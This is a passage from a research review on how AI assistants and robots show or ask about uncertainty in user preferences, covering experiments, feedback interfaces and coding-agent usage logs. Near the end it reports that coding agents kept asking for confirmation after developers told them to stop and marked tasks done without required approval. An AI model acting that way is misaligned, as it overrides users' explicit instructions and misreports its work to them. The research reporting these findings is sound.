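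A poor question also seemed to make people engage less with the next search page. When a good question appeared above the results, people spent 31 seconds on the page if the previous question had been good and 18 seconds if it had been poor. They saved about twice as many relevant results after a good question (0.65 per page, compared with 0.32). The researchers report statistical significance only for comparisons with the group that saw no questions, so these differences are suggestive at best.

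People who saw no questions spent the longest on each page, at 47 seconds, but they also made far fewer searches, so their time per page is a poor measure of how carefully they checked overall. Users given a list of search results also still have to compare sources and choose among them. An assistant that gives one tailored answer leaves them less of this work to do, and so fewer chances to notice a mistake.

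### Statements of doubt

An assistant can also say that it isn't sure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant that got four questions right and four wrong. The first group saw plain answers. In the second, half of the assistant's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". A fourth group had no assistant.

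First-person doubt reduced people's agreement with the assistant from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal phrases had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. People were also more likely to search the internet themselves when an answer expressed first-person doubt (34%, compared with 23% for the same assistant's other answers).

The assistant's stated doubt reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it. When the assistant was wrong and said in the first person that it wasn't sure, people got only 52% of the questions right, compared with 65% on the same questions for people with no assistant. The assistant was wrong unusually often in this experiment, so any reduction in reliance looks more useful than it would be with an accurate assistant.

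First-person hedging raised accuracy by nine points in this experiment, although *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that hedging lowers acceptance without improving accuracy. The results give some support to the broader worry that expressing doubt may reduce reliance everywhere instead of only where the system is wrong. When the assistant was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw doubt. People in the first-person group seem to have become warier of the assistant as a whole, and they were less willing to use it again.

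The effect of the impersonal phrases may have been more confined to the answers that contained them. People who saw these phrases agreed with 71% of the doubtful answers and 85% of the others, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 73% and 80%, and the difference was not significant. A warning that affects only its own answer would be better for targeting, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

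Kim and colleagues suggest avoiding first-person statements of confidence, because earlier research found that they can increase over-reliance.

Their own experiment used factual questions, which have right answers that can be looked up. They also added doubt to answers at random, so it didn't show people which answers were wrong. An assistant should help people more if it expresses doubt where it is likely to be wrong, provided it can tell where that is. In the smart lock example, saying that it hasn't compared the delivery date with the deadline would be more useful than a general "I'm not sure."

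### Remedies for reduced checking

Zheng and colleagues propose a specific statement of this kind as one remedy, with the assistant telling people which parts of a recommendation reflect their answers, which requirements it has checked, and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn that just marking a topic as "covered" could make the problem worse. They haven't tested such messages, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports related evidence that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people check its output in three areas.

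Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the assistant do more of the checking itself. It has a record of the questions it asked, so it could check the requirements more carefully in the parts of its answer related to those questions. In the smart lock example, it would compare the bracket's two-week delivery time with the one-week deadline before recommending the bracket. The user would have no extra work, but this approach works only if the assistant can detect the kind of mistake it has just made. It is also untested as a remedy for users checking less after the assistant asks questions.

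Their third proposal is that, after the recommendation, the assistant ask another question that refers people back to their requirements. For example, it might ask whether the proposed schedule meets the deadline, rather than "Does this look good?" This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think about a decision before they accept advice on it.

Cognitive forcing has better evidence behind it than the other two proposals. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found in a 2021 experiment that it reduced over-reliance, although people liked it less. Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that questions that prompt people to reason about an AI system's claims can help them recognise flawed ones. Neither experiment tested whether such methods get people checking again after an assistant has asked about their preferences. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026)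 notes that cognitive forcing takes effort, so an assistant that used it on every paragraph would probably annoy people. Zheng and colleagues recommend it only where a mistake would matter.

Links to sources, a more familiar remedy, would not have exposed the faults in their experiment, because every paragraph had a link and every faulty paragraph reported its source accurately. Anyone who checked the source for the lock would have found that the bracket did take two weeks to arrive. People could find the mistake only by comparing that fact with what they had asked for.

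## Studies of visual displays of learned preferences

A display can show everything a system has learned about a person's preferences at once, and the person can look at it whenever they like, whereas questions cover one preference at a time and require the person to remember what earlier ones settled. The display can be a profile that lists preferences, a map of the options, a set of sample behaviours, or an overlay on a robot's workspace.

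### Drawing the dish robot's belief

In a profile, the dish robot's belief takes two lines:

| Preference | Best guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stack the dishes or spread them out | Stack them | 95% |
| Carry plates low or high | Undecided | 50% each |

An owner who wants the dishes spread out can spot the mistake in the first line, even though the robot is confident about it. But a profile requires named features, and a neural network's parameters don't have names.

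A map, which doesn't need names, arranges possible motions on a chart and colours each one by how much the robot's predictions of its score vary. The table gives the numbers for such a map. Each weight is again either +2 or −2, and there is no limit on how high the arm can carry plates it will stack.

| Motion | Average predicted score | Spread of the predictions (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
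| Stacks, carries low | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Stacks, carries high | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Scatters, carries low | 0 | 0 |
| Scatters, carries high | 0 | 2.0 |

This map misleadingly makes low plates look settled and high plates look doubtful, although the robot is evenly split between them. This happens because a height of zero adds nothing to the score, whatever the owner wants. A better map would show how unsure the robot is about the difference in score between two motions. The predicted difference between stacking low and stacking high is +2 or −2 with equal probability, a spread of 2. For two low motions, one that stacks and one that scatters, the spread is 0.9. The map would then correctly show that the robot is less sure about height than about stacking versus scattering.

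Sample behaviours are easier to read than either. The robot draws several possible owners from its belief and shows the best motion for each. About half of the motions would be low and half high, and nearly all would end in a stack. But there is a 60% chance that none of ten samples shows scattered dishes, so a viewer can easily miss the robot's remaining doubt about stacking.

Mullen and colleagues' headset displayed overlays showing a path from the robot's hand to each possible goal, with spheres for the hand's position and arrows for its angle. Paths to goals with a probability near zero were transparent, and the others ranged from dull grey to bright orange as the probability rose. For the dish robot, a low and a high path would appear in the same colour, both leading to the stack. An owner who wants the dishes spread out would see that both paths end in the wrong place.

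The headset alone reduced teaching time only when people were teaching the robot to avoid an obstacle. Mullen and colleagues did not measure whether people's corrections addressed what the robot was unsure about.

In a case study in their 2023 review, Habibian and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot arm to put the legs on a chair. The robot trained several networks on the same corrections and highlighted the parts of the task where the networks chose different actions. People taught it with no display, with a monitor, and with a headset and wristband. Their ratings of how quickly the robot learned and how much they trusted it differed significantly across the three setups. These ratings measure people's impressions. Because people used the headset and wristband together, it is also hard to attribute any benefit to the headset's drawings.

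### Interfaces for training from human feedback

People who train a reward model usually see two clips or texts and pick the better one. The program may have chosen that pair because its reward models disagree about it, but the person cannot know this.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show people where the disagreement is. Their screen arranges the behaviours of a simulated robot around a circle, with similar ones together. Grey lines join behaviours that three separately trained reward models disagree about, and coloured lines join those the person has already compared. The person can compare single behaviours or whole groups. To suggest two groups, the program looks for a high value of

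$$s(g_1,g_2)=\frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\,v_{\text{within}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $v_{\text{between}}$ is the models' average disagreement about pairs from different groups, $v_{\text{within}}$ is their average disagreement about pairs from the same group, and $r$ is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Kompatscher and colleagues left the models' predicted scores off the screen to avoid influencing people's judgments. But this also hides any mistake that all three models share, because no grey line marks it.

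Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. They spent 21 minutes using this screen and 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the new screen. Part of this increase comes from how the program counts preferences, since comparing a group of three with a group of eight counts as eight. They also made slightly fewer errors with the new screen (10.8% compared with 12.8%). The robots they trained with it scored 61% higher on average, but the study was too small to establish this difference.

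The study doesn't show what the grey lines contributed, because the new screen also had groups, an overview and a record of past comparisons, and the researchers didn't test a version that left out only the lines. They also told participants to follow the program's suggestions two thirds of the time, so they partly decided what participants gave feedback on.

The paper's simulations tested different ways of choosing which behaviours to compare. When every simulated user gave the same number of preferences, choosing groups of behaviours by how much the models disagreed about them trained the worst robots, with an average normalised score of about 0. Choosing single pairs by disagreement gave 0.58. A simulated user that ignored disagreement and chose groups covering the whole range from bad to good behaviour reached 0.92, although the difference from single pairs was not significant. This user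 had access to the true reward of every behaviour, which real people can only estimate. Still, a person's own sense of which comparisons matter may be at least as useful as being shown what the models are unsure about.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six feedback interfaces, including the one for OpenAI's InstructGPT. As Shi describes them, only the groupwise screen shows people anything about the reward model's uncertainty. Another interface, DxHF, splits two answers into separate claims and fades each claim according to its relevance to the user's request. People could easily take faint text for doubtful text, so showing uncertainty in this interface would require a different visual cue. The paper offers a framework for designing feedback interfaces but doesn't test whether showing uncertainty improves feedback.

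People who see what a model is unsure about might also give a different kind of feedback. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for experiments in which people can rate, rank, correct or demonstrate behaviour, or point out its important features. Researchers could use such a system to test whether people who see that a model is unsure about one feature choose to describe that feature instead of comparing more clips.

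### Profiles that people can edit

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether people can improve a model of their preferences by editing it. A language model listed reasons for choosing between many pairs of options, then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth and intensity of action. About 450 people then made 20 choices between films, and another 450 made 20 choices about moral dilemmas.

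After each choice, some participants saw what the program had inferred from it on three dimensions. One group could keep or remove each inference. Another could change it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers then compared how well the program predicted each participant's other choices with and without the edits. Participants also compared the two resulting profiles. Positive ratings in the table mean they preferred the profile that used their edits.

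| Subject and type of edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

People preferred the edited profile in all four cases, even where their edits had not improved the predictions. A study that measured only which profile people liked would have counted every case as a success.

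The accuracy results show that many of the edits gave the program useful information, but not that people found its mistakes. The program chose which inferences to show people based on how much the two options differed on each dimension, not on how uncertain the inferences were. The edits helped most when people had made only a few choices and the program had little other evidence, which is consistent with the idea that corrections are most useful where uncertainty is greatest.

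The profiles also showed how strongly people seemed to feel, but not how sure the program was. The scale had a level for "indifferent" but none for "not enough evidence", so it could not separate the two. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that could make this distinction, because it attaches a confidence to each statement about its user. It revises the statement and its confidence when new observations support or contradict the statement. A profile page could show that confidence next to the statement.

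Recent work on recommender systems has focused on making edits take effect. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender that gives a person's edits lasting priority over what it infers, and measures how the edits affect the parts of the system that find and rank items. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) lets people temporarily emphasise a mood or genre without giving up their long-term profile. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tests whether plain-language profiles predict people's ratings as well as their full review histories do. This work matters for correction because an edit is useless if it doesn't affect the recommendations. But a recommender could do well on all these measures even if its users edited entries that were already right.

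Small studies suggest that people like having a profile to adjust. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people saw sliders representing how they liked a system to find out what they wanted. All three generally agreed with what the system had learned, and preferred the sliders to a checklist of individual settings. Their explanations also revealed preferences that their behaviour had not. The study did not test whether moving the sliders corrected errors.

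A profile can also change how people see themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared an AI system's ratings of them with their own and could look at the evidence for each of the system's ratings. Some then revised their self-ratings. This is useful if the evidence reminds them of something they overlooked. But if the system is wrong and the person defers to it, the error remains even though the two now agree.

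Most of these studies combine seeing a profile with being able to change it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) separates the two, though its profile covers demographics rather than preferences. Its 19 participants asked a chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary version, a version that displayed the demographic details the chatbot had inferred about them, and a version that also let them change those details. The researchers compared the inferences with what participants said about themselves, and studied participants' experience and trust.

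None of these studies examined the memory pages of commercial assistants, so they don't establish whether those pages show how confident the assistant is about each entry.

### Profiles of what students know

Teaching software also shows people what it has inferred about them, in displays called open learner models. These usually describe what a student knows, not what the student wants. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes one that estimates the probability that a student has mastered each skill and shows it as a "skill bar". Students have to assess themselves before they can see the bar. The same step could help with preference profiles, because it would record what people thought before the system could influence them.

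However, if the program is completely uncertain whether a student has mastered fractions, the skill bar is half full, and the student will probably read it as "half mastered". Similarly, if the dish robot were uncertain about carrying height, a half-full bar would look like a preference for a medium height. A designer could avoid this by showing the best guess as a point and the uncertainty as a band around it.

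*TrueLearn* (2023), a software library that models learners' knowledge with probabilities, notes that learners find some visual displays of their knowledge easier to use than others. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports early evidence that open learner models help people practise job interviews and assess their own algebra skills. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutoring system more when they could not change its assessment of them. If this holds more widely, trust is a poor measure of displays meant to invite corrections. None of this evidence separates the effect of showing uncertainty from that of showing the profile itself.

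### How finely to mark uncertainty

Two studies from 2026 give the closest evidence on how detailed uncertainty marks should be. Both are about facts, so their results may not apply to preferences.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty. Another saw uncertain words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each, and a fourth saw a single bar for the whole answer. People could follow links or search the web before they decided.

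Marking individual words made people agree with the model more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% without marks. Agreement rose by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, possibly because most words had little or no shading, which made the answer look reliable. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to factual accuracy, because a model can split probability between two synonyms while giving their shared meaning a high probability.

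Marking the arguments did not change how often people agreed, but people who saw the marks checked less. They clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. So a display of uncertainty can reduce checking, as clarifying questions did for the people choosing door locks and hotels. People who saw the marks searched for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while people who saw no marks did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. This is only indirect evidence that the diagram helped people direct their searches to wrong answers.

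None of the marks made people's final answers more accurate. The model often had high confidence when it was wrong, which limits how much any display of its confidence can help. Uncertainty was also calculated and drawn in different ways for the three displays, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in their results.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what people chose to check. Eighteen people had to prepare a long AI-written text for a teammate but could check only five points in it. A simpler display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens instead highlighted particular words, claims or contradictions and ranked them by how likely they were to be wrong. It also explained each doubt and suggested a way to check it.

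With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on points that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported less mental effort. They also judged more of the points correctly (72.5% compared with 62.5%), but this difference was not significant. Both displays estimated uncertainty in much the same way, so the improvement came largely from how U-Lens presented it. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ranking, the explanations or the finer marks.

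U-Lens helped participants direct their checks to errors it had marked, but some stopped reading the unmarked text carefully. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The number of wasted checks doesn't measure this risk, because a person can use all five checks well and still miss a serious unmarked error.

A ranked list of the dish robot's doubts would carry the same risk for an owner who wants the dishes spread out, because the robot has little doubt about stacking and would list it far below height. But preferences are easier to check than medical facts, because owners usually know what they want without looking it up. A short profile can therefore list all the preferences the robot is sure of below the ones it is unsure of, and the owner needs only a few seconds to notice that "stack the dishes" is wrong.

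## Records of assistants in everyday use

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the task and knew the right result. Logs of everyday use lack both advantages, but they show how often assistants ask questions of people doing real work, and how often those people step in.

Search engines kept such logs before chat assistants became common. In 2020, Microsoft's Bing responded to some ambiguous searches by showing a question above the results, with up to five clickable answers. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) draws on 74.6 million displays of these questions. According to *MIMICS* (2020), a dataset from the same feature, Bing generated the questions mainly from users' past clicks and reworded searches. The questions probably reflected what people in general had meant by a search more than any uncertainty about what the current user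 wanted.

A click shows that someone noticed the question and found an answer that fitted. When someone doesn't click, the reason is harder to tell because the results were already on the page. They may have found what they wanted in the results, disliked all five answers, or never looked at the question.

### How often a coding agent asks

More recent records come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask the user multiple-choice questions, and it has a plan mode, in which it proposes a plan before starting work. By default it asks permission to run commands and edit files, and users can stop it at any time, according to *Claude Code*, its entry in the AI Agent Index.

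Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Its unit of counting is the turn, which begins with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Both became more common on harder tasks, but questions increased faster. The agent asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

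Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found the reverse order in sessions that developers had agreed to publish.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500,000 with Claude Code | Almost 18,000, about 69% of them with Claude Code |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Users | Claude Code users in general | Open-source developers who opted in to public logging |
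| What counted as a question | A stop to consult the user, as classified by Claude | Apparently, a use of the agent's question tool |
| More common in Claude Code | Questions | Interruptions (3.5–5.2% of turns, compared with 3.0–3.2% for questions) |

Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues' data contain 8,601 uses of the question tool and about 229,000 prompts. That is 3.8 uses per 100 prompts, close to the rate they report, which suggests that they counted only questions asked with the tool. Such a count would miss questions an agent asks in an ordinary reply, such as "Should I update the tests too?" The samples also differ. About 16% of the published sessions come from the company that makes the logging software.

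Neither study measured how often the agent was unsure about a preference. Anthropic had Claude sort the agent's reasons for stopping. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval in 11%. In another 33%, it asked for test results, diagnostic information, passwords or access, which it would have needed whatever the user preferred. People's reasons for interrupting the agent were just as mixed. They supplied technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and changed the requirements in 5%, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

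Some questions that assistants ask may not express doubt about what the person wants. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses the logs of one project in which a person directed coding agents to speed up low-level code. Claude Code asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop, which an agent can offer without any such doubt.

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

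### What people correct

Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in Baumann and colleagues' data, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The figure is approximate, because a language model identified the pushback and agreed with human annotators on 79% of test messages. It may also miss corrections phrased as questions, since the model's instructions listed "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message that isn't pushback. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, 12 of the 19 corrections were phrased as questions.

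Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what had gone wrong before developers objected. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which developers objected from 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an early release of Baumann and colleagues' data. Ambiguous or incomplete instructions contributed to only 15% of the episodes. In one mistake that a question could have prevented, a developer asked for pagination (separate pages to click through) and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly.

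In 36% of the episodes, however, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, so a clarifying question would not have addressed the problem. Showing preference uncertainty might therefore prevent only a minority of the corrections that coding agents receive. The size of that minority is uncertain, because the model couldn't determine the cause in 27% of episodes, and its labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time. Tang and colleagues also left out preferences beyond what developers had asked for and evidently intended, because chat logs don't give reliable evidence of them.

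Interruptions at the planning stage provide some evidence that people correct an agent when it shows them what it is about to do. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the command that moves the agent from planning to execution makes up 0.1% of all the commands and tools it uses, but 14.7% of the last ones before an interruption. People often redirected the agent at this point, before it had changed any code. As with Sophie's gaze in the kitchen game, the plan comes with a pause, which may itself explain some of the corrections. The counts also don't show whether people changed the parts of the plan that the agent was unsure about.

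### Developers' rules on asking

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In early 2025, OpenAI replaced this with a guideline to state assumptions and ask "when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Context can override a guideline without an explicit instruction from the user.

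OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This resembles the earlier test for when a hedged action makes a question unnecessary.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the new guidance on ambiguity in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should cover all the likely meanings of a request if possible, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should also check with people who might not stand by their request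 on reflection.

Hedging by covering every meaning of a request works better in text than in physical work, because the dish robot can't carry the same plate both low and high at once.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a section to its Model Spec on how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz, models should work this information into their answers silently or naturally when possible. This spares people constant reminders of what the system remembers. But if an answer silently relies on a mistaken memory, the person may not discover which preference to correct. Under the same version, models should not treat a prediction of someone's decision as a decision that person has already made.

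Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent document.

Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "as needed" leave open how unsure an assistant should be before it asks a question. In the mathematical models, the designer settles this by setting a penalty for asking. A language model has to judge each case from its training and instructions.

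The published rules are also weak evidence of what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Many prompts to Claude Code are routine requests, such as saving changes or explaining existing code, so a question rate of 3% doesn't by itself show that it asks too little. The evidence that models ask too little is clearer where every request is vague. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators would each have asked a question for at least 96% of vague requests, but Qwen3.5-27B asked one for only about 2% when it wasn't instructed to.

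### What users say about questions and what they do

Tang and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, even after repeated complaints. Other developers complained that the agent had marked tasks as done without getting the explicit approval they had required. Developers therefore differ in whether they want to be asked, and the agent's instructions often show which they prefer.

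People's behavior suggests that they want fewer permission requests as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt.

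Turning off permission requests is not evidence that people dislike clarifying questions, because a request such as "May I run this command?" doesn't tell users which of their preferences the agent is unsure about. In the initial interviews about the health assistant, most people preferred to be asked questions first, but people discussing their own symptoms in a research session may be more patient than a developer waiting for code.

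Users' comments in logs probably make an agent's questions look less welcome than they are, because people who find a question annoying may complain to the agent, while those who find it useful can answer it without saying so.

### What logs cannot settle

Comparing turns with and without a question can mislead developers about whether a coding agent's questions reduce later corrections, because harder tasks tend to produce both more questions and more corrections. In Baumann and colleagues' data, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when people wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when they wanted code explained or tested. People also interrupted and pushed back more often when they wanted code written or changed.

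Useless questions can look harmful if the agent asks them more often on hard turns. In a hypothetical set of 100 hard turns and 100 easy ones, the agent asks a question in ten of the hard turns and two of the easy ones. People correct 60% of hard turns and 30% of easy ones, whether or not the agent asks anything. They therefore correct 55% of the turns with a question and 44% of those without.

Differences between users can bias the comparison the other way. Baumann and colleagues identified "vague requesters", who leave many decisions to the agent and don't correct it in detail, and "expert nitpickers", who give precise instructions and many small corrections. If agents ask vague requesters more questions because these users leave more undecided, a comparison between users could make questions seem to prevent corrections.

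A lack of corrections is also ambiguous. When agents wrote at least 99% of the code that developers saved, developers kept 65% of what the agents had written, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the work. Baumann and colleagues note that the code could have been better or that people could have examined it less. Less checking is the more plausible explanation because the fully agent-written code introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line, although the projects may also have differed. Similarly, the questions that led people to accept more faulty recommendations in the controlled experiment would appear to have worked if judged from a log.

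A fall in corrections is easier to interpret alongside a separate measure of success. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall looks more like a sign of improvement than of staff paying less attention, although the success ratings came from Claude itself.

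Many corrections also never appear in the conversation. Developers deleted or left out about 30% of the code that agents had written, and someone who fixes a line by hand may not tell the agent. If a developer abandons the work, the session may never enter Baumann and colleagues' data. A log can show that an agent wrongly chose endless scrolling, but it seldom shows how many similar choices the agent got right without asking, so it can't show how often a question would have been worth the interruption.

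A company could avoid several of these problems by running an experiment inside its product. When the agent was about to ask a question and a wrong guess would be easy to undo, the program would randomly withhold the question half the time. The cases with and without questions would then involve similar tasks and users. Independent reviewers would still have to examine the finished work, including work that nobody had corrected, to find mistakes that users missed.
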